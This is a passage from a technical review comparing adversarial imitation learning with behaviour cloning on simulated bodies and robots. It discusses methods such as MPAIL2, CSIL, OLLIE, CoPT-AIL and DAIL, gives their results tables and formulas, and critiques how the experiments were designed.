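| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL used between a quarter and a half as many steps as OPT-AIL, and scored about the same on two tasks and far better on Humanoid. The behavioral cloning scores are suspiciously low for 64 demonstrations, which is common in this literature.

To support the idea that rewards are simpler than policies, Li, Zhou and Zhang shrank the reward and policy networks in turn on Walker. Halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score, while cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced it from 4,170 to 705. But other methods reach expert level on these tasks with 256 units, so the drop may be due more to how MB-AIL trains its policy than to how complicated a walking policy has to be.

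### Planning with the model

A learner can also use its model to plan while it acts. Before each action, it generates many short action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and scores the predictions. It then generates more sequences close to the best ones, takes the first action of the resulting sequence, and plans again from the new state.

Li, Huang and Su combined this kind of planning with IQ-Learn's implied reward in *Reward-Free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2025). Their method, IQ-MPC, has no discriminator, and its model trains without a reward. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, IQ-MPC looked three actions ahead and tried 512 action sequences in each of six rounds of refinement. RECON matched or beat it on all eight tasks, so removing the adversary gave IQ-MPC no general advantage there.

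SAILOR, from *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) by Jain, Mohta and colleagues, starts from a cloned policy and plans at test time to recover from its mistakes. It addresses a weakness Pomerleau noticed in 1988: good demonstrations rarely show how to recover. A planner can look for a way back without a demonstration, as long as the model predicts the states after a mistake well enough.

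Planning made adversarial imitation practical on real robot arms. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained robots to push a block, pick up and place an object, and put a mug on a plate. Their method, MPAIL2, started from random networks and learned from 10 to 15 demonstrations by a human operator, which recorded camera images and joint positions but no actions. It learned pick-and-place in under 40 minutes, including the time a person spent resetting the objects.

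MPAIL2 trains its reward to separate the demonstrations from everything in the replay buffer. It learns to turn the robot's images into latent states only by predicting what happens next. In a simulated test where the reward and value also shaped the latent states, the representation collapsed in four of five training runs, and successes fell by more than half.

The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. The best version is the one, among those saved every ten runs, that later had the highest success rate, and the last is the version at the end of training. Diffusion cloning, which trains a diffusion policy on the demonstrations, also received the demonstrators' actions.

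| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner, best | No planner, last | DAC | Diffusion cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block push | 100% | 62% | 64% | 34% | 0% | 94% |
| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 16% | 0% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 34% |

The last version's scores are more realistic, since picking the best version takes success labels. On those scores, cloning was clearly better than MPAIL2 at pushing the block, about equal with the mug, and far behind on pick-and-place. In the pick-and-place task, the robot trained with MPAIL2 at first continued the demonstrated movement after missing a grasp, as the cloned policy did. After about ten minutes of practice, it tried the grasp again without having been rewarded for doing so.

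Early in training, while the reward was still changing quickly, acting by planning succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in simulation than acting with the policy alone. Once the reward settled, the policy did better, so Han and colleagues suggest handing control to the policy later in training.

As with V-MAIL, the model helped with related tasks. A robot that had learned to push a block one way reached its best performance at pushing it the other way in 20 minutes, compared with 50 minutes from scratch. For pick-and-place in a new direction, transfer raised the best success rate from 53% to 94%, but the last version succeeded only 47% of the time, little better than the 43% from scratch. MPAIL2 also learned block pushing from the images of a single fixed camera, reaching a best success rate of 63%, compared with 26% for cloning. Those videos showed the robot, so learning from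 videos of people remains untested.

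## Using demonstrations to start or speed up adversarial training, 2016 to 2026

Behaviour cloning needs no environment steps, and adversarial training can correct the drift that remains after cloning. The two can be combined by cloning the expert first and then continuing with GAIL from the cloned policy. Ho and Ermon suggested this in 2016 to speed up GAIL, but reported no results for it. Researchers who tried it found repeatedly that the cloned policy soon got worse and lost its head start.

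Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) published scores for this combination in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*. Each number in the table averages 60 runs, 20 from each of three trained policies. The second-to-last column gives the scores for their own remedy, which keeps a cloning term in GAIL's loss.

| Task | Random | BC | GAIL | BC, then GAIL | GAIL with cloning term | Expert |
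|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −327 | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | 4,067 |
| HalfCheetah | −923 | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 | 4,501 |
| Hopper | 15 | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 3,593 |
| Reacher | −137 | −87 | −10 | −10 | −8 | −4 |
| Walker | −3 | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | 6,513 |

On Hopper, behavioral cloning followed by GAIL scored about the same as a random policy in the end, although either method alone did far better. On Ant, the combination scored less than half as much as either method alone. These results fit Orsini and colleagues' finding that starting from a cloned policy hardly helps.

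### Why the cloned policy deteriorates

GAIL's discriminator starts with random weights, so its first rewards don't depend on the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in some state, and the cloned policy takes it 95% of the time. A well-trained discriminator would output about 0.51 for that action and 0 for the others. GAIL's rewards would then be 0.72 and 0, and the policy would improve. An untrained discriminator might output 0.5 for the expert's action and 0.6 for another. The rewards would then be 0.69 and 0.92, and the update would make the wrong action more likely.

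Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *OLLIE* by pretraining policies with several offline methods and continuing each one with GAIL. With untrained discriminators, every policy got worse at first. They largely fixed this by collecting more than 100 rollouts from each pretrained policy and training its discriminator on them before GAIL began. If each rollout lasts 1,000 steps, this takes over 100,000 environment steps per policy, which is far fewer than GAIL's 25 million but about as many as some model-based methods need in total.

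An untrained critic can do similar damage even when the reward is correct, because the policy moves towards any actions to which the critic assigns high values. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, saw this when they tried to improve pretrained robot policies using ordinary RL with a given reward and no discriminator. On one task, one of the RL methods took about 300,000 steps just to return to the pretrained policy's performance.

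The discriminator cannot fully explain the scores in the table either. Jena and colleagues had trained it to tell the expert from the cloned policy, and the policy still collapsed on Hopper. They suspect that cloning on only 70% of the demonstrations made the network generalise worse than one trained from scratch. Another possible cause is that their policy and value estimate shared hidden layers, so errors in an untrained value estimate could have disturbed the policy directly.

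### Keeping a cloning term in the loss

Jena and colleagues' remedy trains the policy on both losses from the start and gradually shifts the weight from cloning to GAIL:

$$L_t=\alpha_t\,L_{\mathrm{BC}}+(1-\alpha_t)\,L_{\mathrm{GAIL}},\qquad \alpha_t=0.933^{\,t},$$

where $t$ counts rounds. The weight on cloning halves every 10 rounds, so it is 0.5 after 10 rounds and 0.03 after 50. While the discriminator is still unreliable, the cloning term keeps pulling the policy back towards the demonstrations. This method learned faster than GAIL and finished at least level with it on all five tasks.

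Jena and colleagues also tested the method with an untrained discriminator and $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. Only the cloning term contained information about the expert, but the policy still outperformed one trained by cloning alone. They think the random rewards kept its actions varied in unfamiliar states, where a cloned policy may strongly favour wrong actions. The rewards may therefore have acted as a regulariser, much as weight decay did in the 2022 retest of cloning. A survival bonus is a less likely cause, since GAIL with an untrained discriminator benefited from such a bonus only on Hopper.

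Penalising departures from a cloned policy can also do harm. Ren, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that if the expert has several distinct ways of doing a task, the penalty can make the learner average them.

### Starting runs from the expert's states

Even with a good reward, the learner has to find the states where it can earn that reward. In the earlier tree-shaped task with 2 actions and 20 steps, if the current reward is 1 at the end of the expert's path and 0 everywhere else, a learner acting at random gets there about once in a million runs. If it can start one step before the end of the expert's path, it needs at most two tries to find the last action. It can then move its starting point back one step at a time and learn the whole path in at most 40 runs.

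*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general version of this argument. In the worst case, the number of environment steps that standard methods need grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas starting from the expert's states makes the growth polynomial in each round. But a learner trained only from those states rarely experiences where its own mistakes lead, so its errors can compound quadratically, as in behavioural cloning. The practical method, FILTER, therefore starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the usual starting states.

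A simulator can place a robot in any recorded state, but it is hard to put a real robot halfway through a stride. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* describes a substitute in which a cloned policy acts first to bring the learner to a useful state. This gave no visible benefit on Humanoid, where the cloned policy was poor.

### Adding expert data to the learner's own

A learner that cannot choose its starting state can still train its critic on the recorded transitions. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes putting the demonstrations into the learner's replay buffer with high rewards. On four MuJoCo tasks, the learner then reached 90% of the expert's performance much sooner.

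*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) changes the critic's target for expert transitions so that it values the next state using the expert's recorded next action. Normally the target uses the action that the current policy would take in that state. Early in training that action may be bad, which makes the expert's states look less valuable than they are.

SQIL had already trained on an equal mix of expert and learner data, but with fixed rewards. Ren and colleagues worked out when such a mix is enough in adversarial training, where an opponent keeps changing the reward. In standard theory, the learner must find the best policy for each new reward. In one of their examples, a small tree, the expert is not the best policy under any reward the opponent can choose. Whenever the learner finds the best path, the opponent moves part of the reward to another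 branch, and the learner has to search the tree again.

This search is unnecessary if the aim is only to do as well as the expert. Let $f_t$ be the reward in round $t$, $J_f(\pi)$ the return of $\pi$ under a reward $f$, and $\bar\pi$ a mixture of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_{f_t}(\pi_E)-J_{f_t}(\pi_t)\big]+\delta_T .$$

The last term, $\delta_T$, measures how much worse the opponent's choices were than the best single reward it could have used throughout. It shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The learner therefore only has to do as well as the expert on average, and it can use the expert's data to see which states to aim for.

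Ren and colleagues built two methods on this result. HyPE trains its critic and policy on equal amounts of expert and learner data. HyPER trains a world model on both kinds of data and starts simulated runs in it from the expert's states. Neither method needs to reset the real environment to those states.

In the MuJoCo tests, each method had 64 demonstrations, enough for plain cloning to match the expert. Ren and colleagues made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. Both of their methods then reached the expert's level sooner than cloning, FILTER and IQ-Learn. HyPER trained for 150,000 environment steps, while the model-free methods trained for a million.

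In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to navigate a large maze. FILTER and the other interactive baselines scored zero. HyPE scored above zero but beat cloning only when allowed to reset to the expert's states. Cloning used no environment steps. HyPER also beat cloning, with resets only inside its model, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the environment steps that HyPE with resets needed.

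### A starting reward from the cloned policy

Expert data in the buffer helps the critic, but the learned reward still starts out random. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, used the cloned policy to define the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\big[\ln\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)-\ln p(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $p$ spreads its probability evenly over all actions and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, so that $p$ has a density of 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1. In a demonstrated state, the cloned policy might be a bell curve centred on the expert's action with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expert's action then earns 2.1, and an action 0.3 away from it earns −2.4. In an unfamiliar state, the cloned policy should have no preference, so every action earns 0. As in SQIL, the critic can then favour actions that lead back to demonstrated states.

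The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward under RL with a suitable entropy bonus, so the reward does not favour moving away from it. Watson and colleagues call such a reward coherent, and their method is known as CSIL. CSIL also pretrains the critic on the demonstrations and penalises departures from the cloned policy. This penalty has a smaller weight than the $\alpha$ in the reward so that the policy can still improve.

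Getting a reward of 0 in unfamiliar states requires a special policy network. An ordinary one tends to choose extreme actions there with great confidence, and the formula would give those actions positive rewards. Watson and colleagues used a wide last layer with periodic functions, which returns the policy to roughly even probabilities away from the data. The mostly positive rewards also created a survival bias like GAIL's, so for robot tasks that end on success, the team shifted all rewards below zero.

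CSIL roughly matched the best of DAC, IQ-Learn, SQIL and PWIL on MuJoCo over ten training runs per setting. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, CSIL matched or beat behavioral cloning, while the adversarial methods did poorly. When Watson and colleagues started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, the benefit of starting from that policy quickly disappeared.

Scherer and colleagues scaled the method up to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They kept pi-0.5 frozen, trained a smaller policy alongside it, and averaged the two models' actions. On six simulated tasks with five training runs each, the new version, CSIL++, was the only method tested that never fell below pi-0.5's starting performance. It raised the success rate on threading from 14% to 92% but made little progress on a long assembly task.

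They also compared rollouts with more demonstrations by training pi-0.5 on 2,000 demonstrations per task instead of 200. On the assembly task, the extra demonstrations worked better than rollouts, raising success from 22% to 54%. On threading, success fell to 2%. On a real arm that had to push a cube along a track, CSIL++ came close to perfect after 50,000 environment steps, or 28 minutes. With the same number of extra steps of human demonstration, pi-0.5 alone reached only about 50%.

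The simulated tasks ended a run when the learner succeeded, which gave it some reward information. CSIL++ also depends on cloning, so Scherer and colleagues expect it to need more environment steps when there are too few demonstrations to clone a good policy.

### A starting discriminator from its formula

GAIL's best discriminator, $p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$, depends only on the ratio $p_E/p_\pi$. Yue and colleagues' method, OLLIE, estimates this ratio without running the policy. It needs a second data set of imperfect runs, which it pools with the demonstrations. If $p_O$ is how often a pair appears in the pool, then

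$$\frac{p_E}{p_\pi}=\frac{p_E/p_O}{p_\pi/p_O}.$$

A classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the pool gives the top ratio. The bottom one comes from an optimisation problem that uses only recorded transitions, and OLLIE also uses it as a weight for each pair when it clones the policy from the pool. Suppose a pair makes up 3% of the expert's data and 1% of the pool, and the new policy should visit it 2% of the time. The two ratios are 3 and 2, and the starting discriminator outputs $1.5/(1.5+1)=0.6$. (Yue and colleagues define the discriminator's output the other way round.)

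GAIL then continues from this policy and discriminator. Yue and colleagues report that the policy did not deteriorate and often reached the expert's level within 10 further runs. Those 10 runs are in addition to the imperfect data, which in their main tests came to 1,000 runs per task, alongside as little as one expert demonstration. On MuJoCo, those 1,000 runs could contain up to a million steps. A company that already has logs of mediocre robot behaviour could use those, but someone starting from nothing would have to collect the data.

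Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, use the discriminator to weight examples for cloning instead of as a reward, because they consider RL's exploration too risky on a working robot. The examples include the robot's own later experience. Yoon and Seo add a regulariser because the discriminator is unreliable early in training, especially when expert data is scarce.

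### CoPT-AIL and its guarantee

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also start from a cloned reward, but continue with adversarial training and prove a bound on the result. Let $\Delta_r(\pi)=J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)$ be the imitation gap under a reward $r$, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. Averaged over $K$ rounds, the true gap splits into two parts:

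$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Delta_{r^*}(\pi_k)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[\Delta_{r^*}(\pi_k)-\Delta_{r_k}(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{reward part}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Delta_{r_k}(\pi_k)}_{\text{policy part}} .$$

The policy part measures how far the learner trails the expert under the rewards it trains on. Its bound depends on how different the first policy is from the expert, so cloning reduces it. In the reward part, from round 2 onwards, the opponent chooses the reward that shows the widest gap between the demonstrations and the learner. The true reward cannot show a wider one, apart from sampling error. This argument does not cover $r_1$, because the algorithm sets it before making any comparison. The remaining reward error is

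$$\frac1K\big[\Delta_{r^*}(\pi_1)-\Delta_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big].$$

To reduce it, the first reward must rank the expert against the cloned policy much as the true reward does. Xu and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses better actions exponentially more often, as in IQ-Learn's policy formula. With undiscounted values over a finite run,

$$\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad Q(s,a)=r^*(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

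Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)=r^*(s,a)-V(s)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The log-probability of the expert's action is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term like AIRL's. As in IQ-Learn, the shaping terms summed over a whole run cancel except for the value of the starting state. That value is the same on average for any two policies, so it doesn't affect a comparison between them. For example, suppose two actions at the last step of a run earn rewards of 1 and 0. Then $V=\ln(e+1)=1.31$, and the log-probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

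The learner does not know $\pi_E$, but a cloned policy approximates it. CoPT-AIL therefore works as follows:

1. Clone the expert's policy and use it as the first policy.
2. Copy it as a separate reward, $r_1(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)$.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the current reward, and shift the policy towards better actions with a penalty for large changes.
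4. Find the reward that most favours the demonstrations over the new policy, and go back to step 3.
5. At the end, pick one of the $K$ policies at random.

CoPT-AIL differs only in step 2 from adversarial training that starts from a cloned policy. Its reward is nearly the same as CSIL's, but CoPT-AIL keeps training the reward against the learner.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the imitation gap is at most

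$$\frac{C|S||A|H^2}{KN}+H\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{N}}+H^2\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{KN}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The terms come from the first reward, the limited number of demonstrations and the policy updates. For a standard method without pretraining, the corresponding bound is

$$H\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|H^3}{N}}+\frac{H^2}{\sqrt K}.$$

Xu and colleagues show that theirs is better once $N$ is at least of order $C\sqrt{|S||A|H^2/K}$.

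The coverage constant $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, between how often the cloned policy visits a state and how often the expert does. It is large when the cloned policy drifts into states the expert rarely visits, so the first term of the bound is weakest when the policy most needs correction. For example, if the cloned policy ends up in a ditch in 5% of runs and the expert does in one run in a million, $C$ is at least 50,000.

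Reward pretraining also improves the bound surprisingly little. With 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 4,000 demonstrations, 1,000 rounds and $C=10$, the bound is about 8.3 without pretraining and 1.33 for CoPT-AIL. But with a cloned policy and an arbitrary first reward between 0 and 1, the reward error is at most $2H/K=0.02$, and the bound is 1.34. The theoretical version solves for a new reward in every round, so a bad first reward affects only one round in 1,000. The neural-network version changes its reward by small gradient steps, so a bad first reward can mislead the policy for much longer, which the theorem does not capture.

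### What the CoPT-AIL experiments support

Xu and colleagues tested the neural-network version of CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole, spinning an object with a finger, and making simple bodies hop, walk or run. Each method had 10 or 20 demonstrations, depending on the task, and three training runs. The baselines were cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER, HyPE, OLLIE and PPIL, which is related to IQ-Learn. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best baseline on every task and needed clearly fewer environment steps on four.

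This comparison favours CoPT-AIL in some ways. Its policy and reward networks had 1,024 units per layer, while the interactive baselines' networks had 256. OLLIE ran without the imperfect data it was designed to use. The comparison also omits CSIL, the closest earlier method.

The ablation is more informative because it isolates the effect of pretraining. Adversarial training from a cloned policy learned about as fast as adversarial training from scratch, and was unstable on the pole and finger tasks. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, most clearly when the walker had to stand or walk. Xu and colleagues also measured the error of the first reward, before division by $K$, on six tasks. Pretraining made this error much smaller on five of them. On the pole task, the error was larger in magnitude but negative, which does not worsen the bound.

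Three training runs are too few to show how reliable the method is. A method that fails in one run out of five would have no failures in three runs about half the time. The small differences between learning curves could also be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole result because the same pattern appears on several tasks.

The theorem does not fill this gap because it assumes exact action values and visit frequencies, so $K$ counts rounds of training, not the environment steps needed to estimate them. It also applies only to finite sets of states and actions, where the learner can keep a separate count for each state. The eight test tasks have continuous states, so the cloned network must extrapolate its log-probabilities to states absent from the demonstrations, and the proof does not bound the error in those values.

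## Direct comparisons on simulated bodies and robots, 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL with three training runs per method, which is fairly typical of the evidence for a new imitation method. Five other tests published between October 2025 and November 2026 compared methods side by side on walking bodies, a table-top game, a humanoid, cars and a robot arm. An adversarial method beat cloning by a wide margin on the walking bodies but had no clear advantage in the table-top game. On the humanoid and in traffic, a hand-written reward beat the learned one.

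### DAIL and the search for a better reward rule

Every adversarial method needs a formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. GAIL and AIRL take theirs from divergences. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used an automated search instead:

1. Start with four known rules, including GAIL's and AIRL's, written as short programs.
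2. Draw 20 pairs of rules at random, and have a language model combine each pair into a new rule.
3. Train policies with each new rule, and measure the Wasserstein distance between their runs and the expert's.
4. Keep the ten best rules and go back to step 2, for ten generations.

The search tried 200 rules in three hours on a simplified version of Space Invaders. With 16 agents per rule and 10 million steps per agent, it used 32 billion environment steps, which is practical only in a very fast simulator. Unlike Orsini and colleagues' tuning, this search didn't use the true reward to choose between candidates.

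Let $x=\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ be the discriminator's log-odds, which AIRL uses directly as its reward. The winning rule, called DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning), is

$$r=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1]=\frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2},$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the log-odds back into $D$. In the three-pair example from the discussion of GAIL, DAIL gives 0.675 at A, 0.025 at B and 0.25 at C. GAIL gives 1.39, 0.29 and 0.69. The learner visits B too often, and GAIL still pays it about a fifth of what it pays at A, while DAIL pays it about a twenty-seventh. Chirra and colleagues think this makes training steadier, because GAIL also rewards behaviour that is close to random.

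On average, DAIL outperformed the four starting rules on tasks that the search had not used, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the MuJoCo tasks. In three simplified Atari games, DAIL beat GAIL under three of five settings for regularising the discriminator, and GAIL won under the other two, one of which was no regularisation. DAIL has no convergence guarantee because its rule does not correspond to a divergence.

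Chirra and colleagues also compared DAIL with behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns one function for both reward and policy. They used ten demonstrations, kept every 20th transition, and trained DAIL for 50 million environment steps. Each score below is the mean of four training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
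|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DAIL | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

Chirra and colleagues write that IQ-Learn failed to beat cloning on three of the four tasks. Its average score was lower than cloning's on all four, though the difference on Walker is within the margin of error. This is hard to reconcile with Garg and colleagues' results, in which IQ-Learn came close to the expert on the same four bodies from one complete demonstration. The two studies differ in simulator and thinning, and the result may also depend on which of the two variants in IQ-Learn's official code Chirra and colleagues ran.

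The cloning baseline is equally hard to interpret because the paper reports no weight decay, early stopping or other settings for the cloned policies. Ten thinned demonstrations contain about 500 state-action pairs, half as many as one complete run, and the 2022 retest had shown how much both gaps in the data and overfitting can hurt cloning. The table therefore shows that DAIL can learn from scattered data where this version of cloning cannot, but not how DAIL would compare with regularised cloning on the full recordings. DAIL's 50 million steps would take a robot 29 days at 20 steps a second.

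On Hopper, a perfect imitator would score 1, but DAIL scored 1.72 and three other adversarial rewards scored about 1.5 or more. The expert was evidently far from optimal, so the score partly measures how much a method outperforms it, not just how well the method imitates.

### Cloning and GAIL in a table-top game

*KlaskTron-IL* tested cloning under more favorable conditions, with complete recordings, training settings chosen by automatic search, and five policies trained at each of four data sizes. The 95% confidence intervals for the four sizes overlapped, so the plateau described earlier, in which 60 times more data did not close the gap to the expert, was not due to one unusual training run.

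As the data grew, the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out states better, and the share of variance they explained rose from 44% to 67%. Their play did not improve, which fits the theory of compounding errors. The unexplained third could be randomness in the expert's actions, or the network, with two layers of 64 units, could have been too small to represent the expert. The researchers did not repeat the test with other architectures.

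The policy cloned from 5 million steps also ran on the physical table without further training. Against the same human opponent, it engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert. It was slower to return to the ball after losing contact, which matches its weakness at recovery in simulation.

GAIL trained for about 5 million environment steps. Its discriminator settled at a loss of about 0.68, just below the 0.69 that guessing would give, and was 55% to 60% accurate. The learner drifted passively towards the centre of the board, although such figures can mean that a learner has become hard to distinguish from the expert. GAIL's peg ended up in the goal in 20% of its games against itself, compared with 16% for the cloned policy. In games between the two, however, GAIL scored about 1.36 goals for each goal by the cloned policy. Only one policy was trained per method, and the cloned one learned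 from 27 minutes of human play, so these results don't establish which method is better.

The researchers tested what the discriminator had learned by changing only the distance between peg and ball in held-out expert data and recording the log-odds. These fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball. But the log-odds ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which keeps $D$ between 0.50 and 0.52. Moving from far away to right beside the ball would raise GAIL's usual reward only from 0.69 to 0.74.

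The researchers caution against attributing the poor play to this weak signal. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator could have separated the two by speed alone. The researchers treat the probe as a measure of what the discriminator responds to, and do not conclude that GAIL is fundamentally unsuited to the game.

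The difference in speed also makes the stable training figures look suspicious. If the learner moved that fast during training, a simple speed threshold would have classified almost every pair correctly. An accuracy of 55% to 60% would then indicate a weak discriminator rather than successful imitation. One possible cause is a stabilising measure that froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%.

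### Learned rewards against hand-written ones

In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) compared GAIL with DeepMimic, a hand-written reward given at each step for matching the corresponding frame of a motion-capture clip. They changed only the reward and used the same RL algorithm, PPO, with the same settings. They trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid on 12 movements such as walking, squatting and hopping. Each reward had five training runs per movement, with up to 300 million environment steps.

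DeepMimic's policies followed the clips more closely than GAIL's. GAIL's median error was about 1.8 times DeepMimic's for joint positions, and 1.8 to 2.2 times DeepMimic's for the positions and rotations of points on the body. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which measures the same errors that DeepMimic directly rewards policies for reducing. DeepMimic also specifies which pose should come next, whereas GAIL rewards poses that resemble the clip whenever they occur. Timing cannot explain the whole difference, because GAIL also did worse on a measure that first aligns the two movements in time.

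The experiment does not show whether GAIL is better than cloning, because it has no cloned policy and both rewards it compares need rollouts. Plain cloning would not have worked with these clips, which record how a body moved but not the motor commands that would make the robot move that way. Al-Hafez and colleagues attribute GAIL's result to the difficulty of training a discriminator on a body with so many joints, but they did not test this explanation. Using the same settings for both methods may also have hurt GAIL, because it has a discriminator to tune as well as a policy.

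*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) did include cloning in a similar test. Its fixed reward falls as the simulated car gets further from the human driver's position at the same moment, or as its speed differs more from the driver's. All the methods used the same network and learned from nuPlan, a collection of human driving recorded in four cities. The table gives scores out of 100, first with the other cars replaying their recorded movements and then with them reacting to the learner.

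| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning combined with RL | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Fixed distance reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |

AIRL was unstable at this scale even with a gradient penalty and other stabilising measures. On a small highway simulator, with three training runs per method, AIRL came close to the fixed reward but took three times as many training steps. The fixed reward also benefited from information that the demonstrations don't contain, since leaving the road or hitting something ended the episode with a penalty.

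Cloning's low score reflects this baseline more than learning from recordings in general. Other planners trained mainly on recordings scored between 77 and 83 in reacting traffic, and the best of them matched the fixed reward's score in replayed traffic. The shared network also takes the car's own speed and steering as inputs. Canevaro and colleagues found that such inputs help their method but hurt planners trained only on recordings, which can learn to continue what the car is already doing.

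### A discriminator for a large robot policy

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions. *TAD* (October 2026) used a discriminator to improve a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind on a single simulated task, putting an object on a plate. The teacher had the same architecture but had been trained with RL, and it succeeded in 93.8% of test runs. The teacher supplied 1,280 runs before training began. The discriminator received only the robot's joint positions at every eighth step and no information about the object.

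The student's success rate rose from 26.2% to 76.6% when success meant the object was on the plate at some point in the run, and from 20.3% to 58.6% when it had to be there at the end. This took 76,800 rollouts of 80 steps each, or about 6.1 million environment steps.

In the alternative method, the teacher scored the student's actions throughout training, which amounts to a constant supply of expert queries. That method reached 81.6% and 59.4% with a fifth of the rollouts. The five-point difference in the first measure could easily be due to chance, since each policy had 256 test runs. On this task, extra rollouts could therefore largely replace expert queries, which is useful when a company lets others run its model but hides its action probabilities.

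In one early attempt, the discriminator reached an accuracy of 99.8%, but the student did not improve. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80% didn't help either. The success rate rose to 68.8% only when the developers increased the student's learning rate, leaving the discriminator's recipe unchanged. These results and those from the table-top game suggest that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the policy is learning. The developers judged each attempt by its success rate, which can't be measured without a reward or success labels.

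The test included no policy cloned from the teacher's 1,280 runs, so it cannot show whether the discriminator was necessary. The developers acknowledge this and also note that they did not test how much the results vary between training runs.

### Why large robot policies are still mostly cloned

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviewed 89 works published up to October 2026. Supervised fine-tuning on the target robot, a form of cloning, is still the default way to adapt vision-language-action models. The initial training is similar, and *LA4VLA* (2026) describes it as learning to predict actions from large collections of robot demonstrations.

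The robot model $\pi_0$ used about 10,000 hours of robot data and LingBot-VLA about 20,000, far more than the benchmarks. LingBot-VLA's results improved steadily as its data grew from 3,000 hours, whereas results in the table-top game plateaued. More hours of varied robot data can add new objects and situations, which more games by the same expert mostly do not.

Adversarial methods are most useful when demonstrations are scarce and rollouts are easy to collect, but for large robot models, demonstrations are often plentiful and rollouts hard to collect. At 20 steps a second, learning one skill with the 6.1 million steps in the plate task would take a real arm about 85 hours of continuous movement, plus the time to reset the objects. But a recorded demonstration can help train many later models.

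Cloning has also become less fragile. Most recent models for handling objects predict a block of future actions at once, which reduces compounding errors. *Physical AI* summarises a study of six offline algorithms in which human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the RL methods could not. The survey therefore advises checking data coverage, action-block length and training choices when a model fails, before blaming supervised learning itself.

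Some developers now train the policy on its own rollouts after cloning, usually with more information than adversarial imitation assumes. RECAP, a method for improving $\pi_{0.6}^*$ (a successor to $\pi_0$), learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. It estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and gives the policy that estimate as an input. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failures.

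The survey describes what developers do but does not compare cloning with adversarial training on the same data, so cloning's popularity is not evidence that it would perform better in such a comparison at this scale.

### Why the rankings disagree

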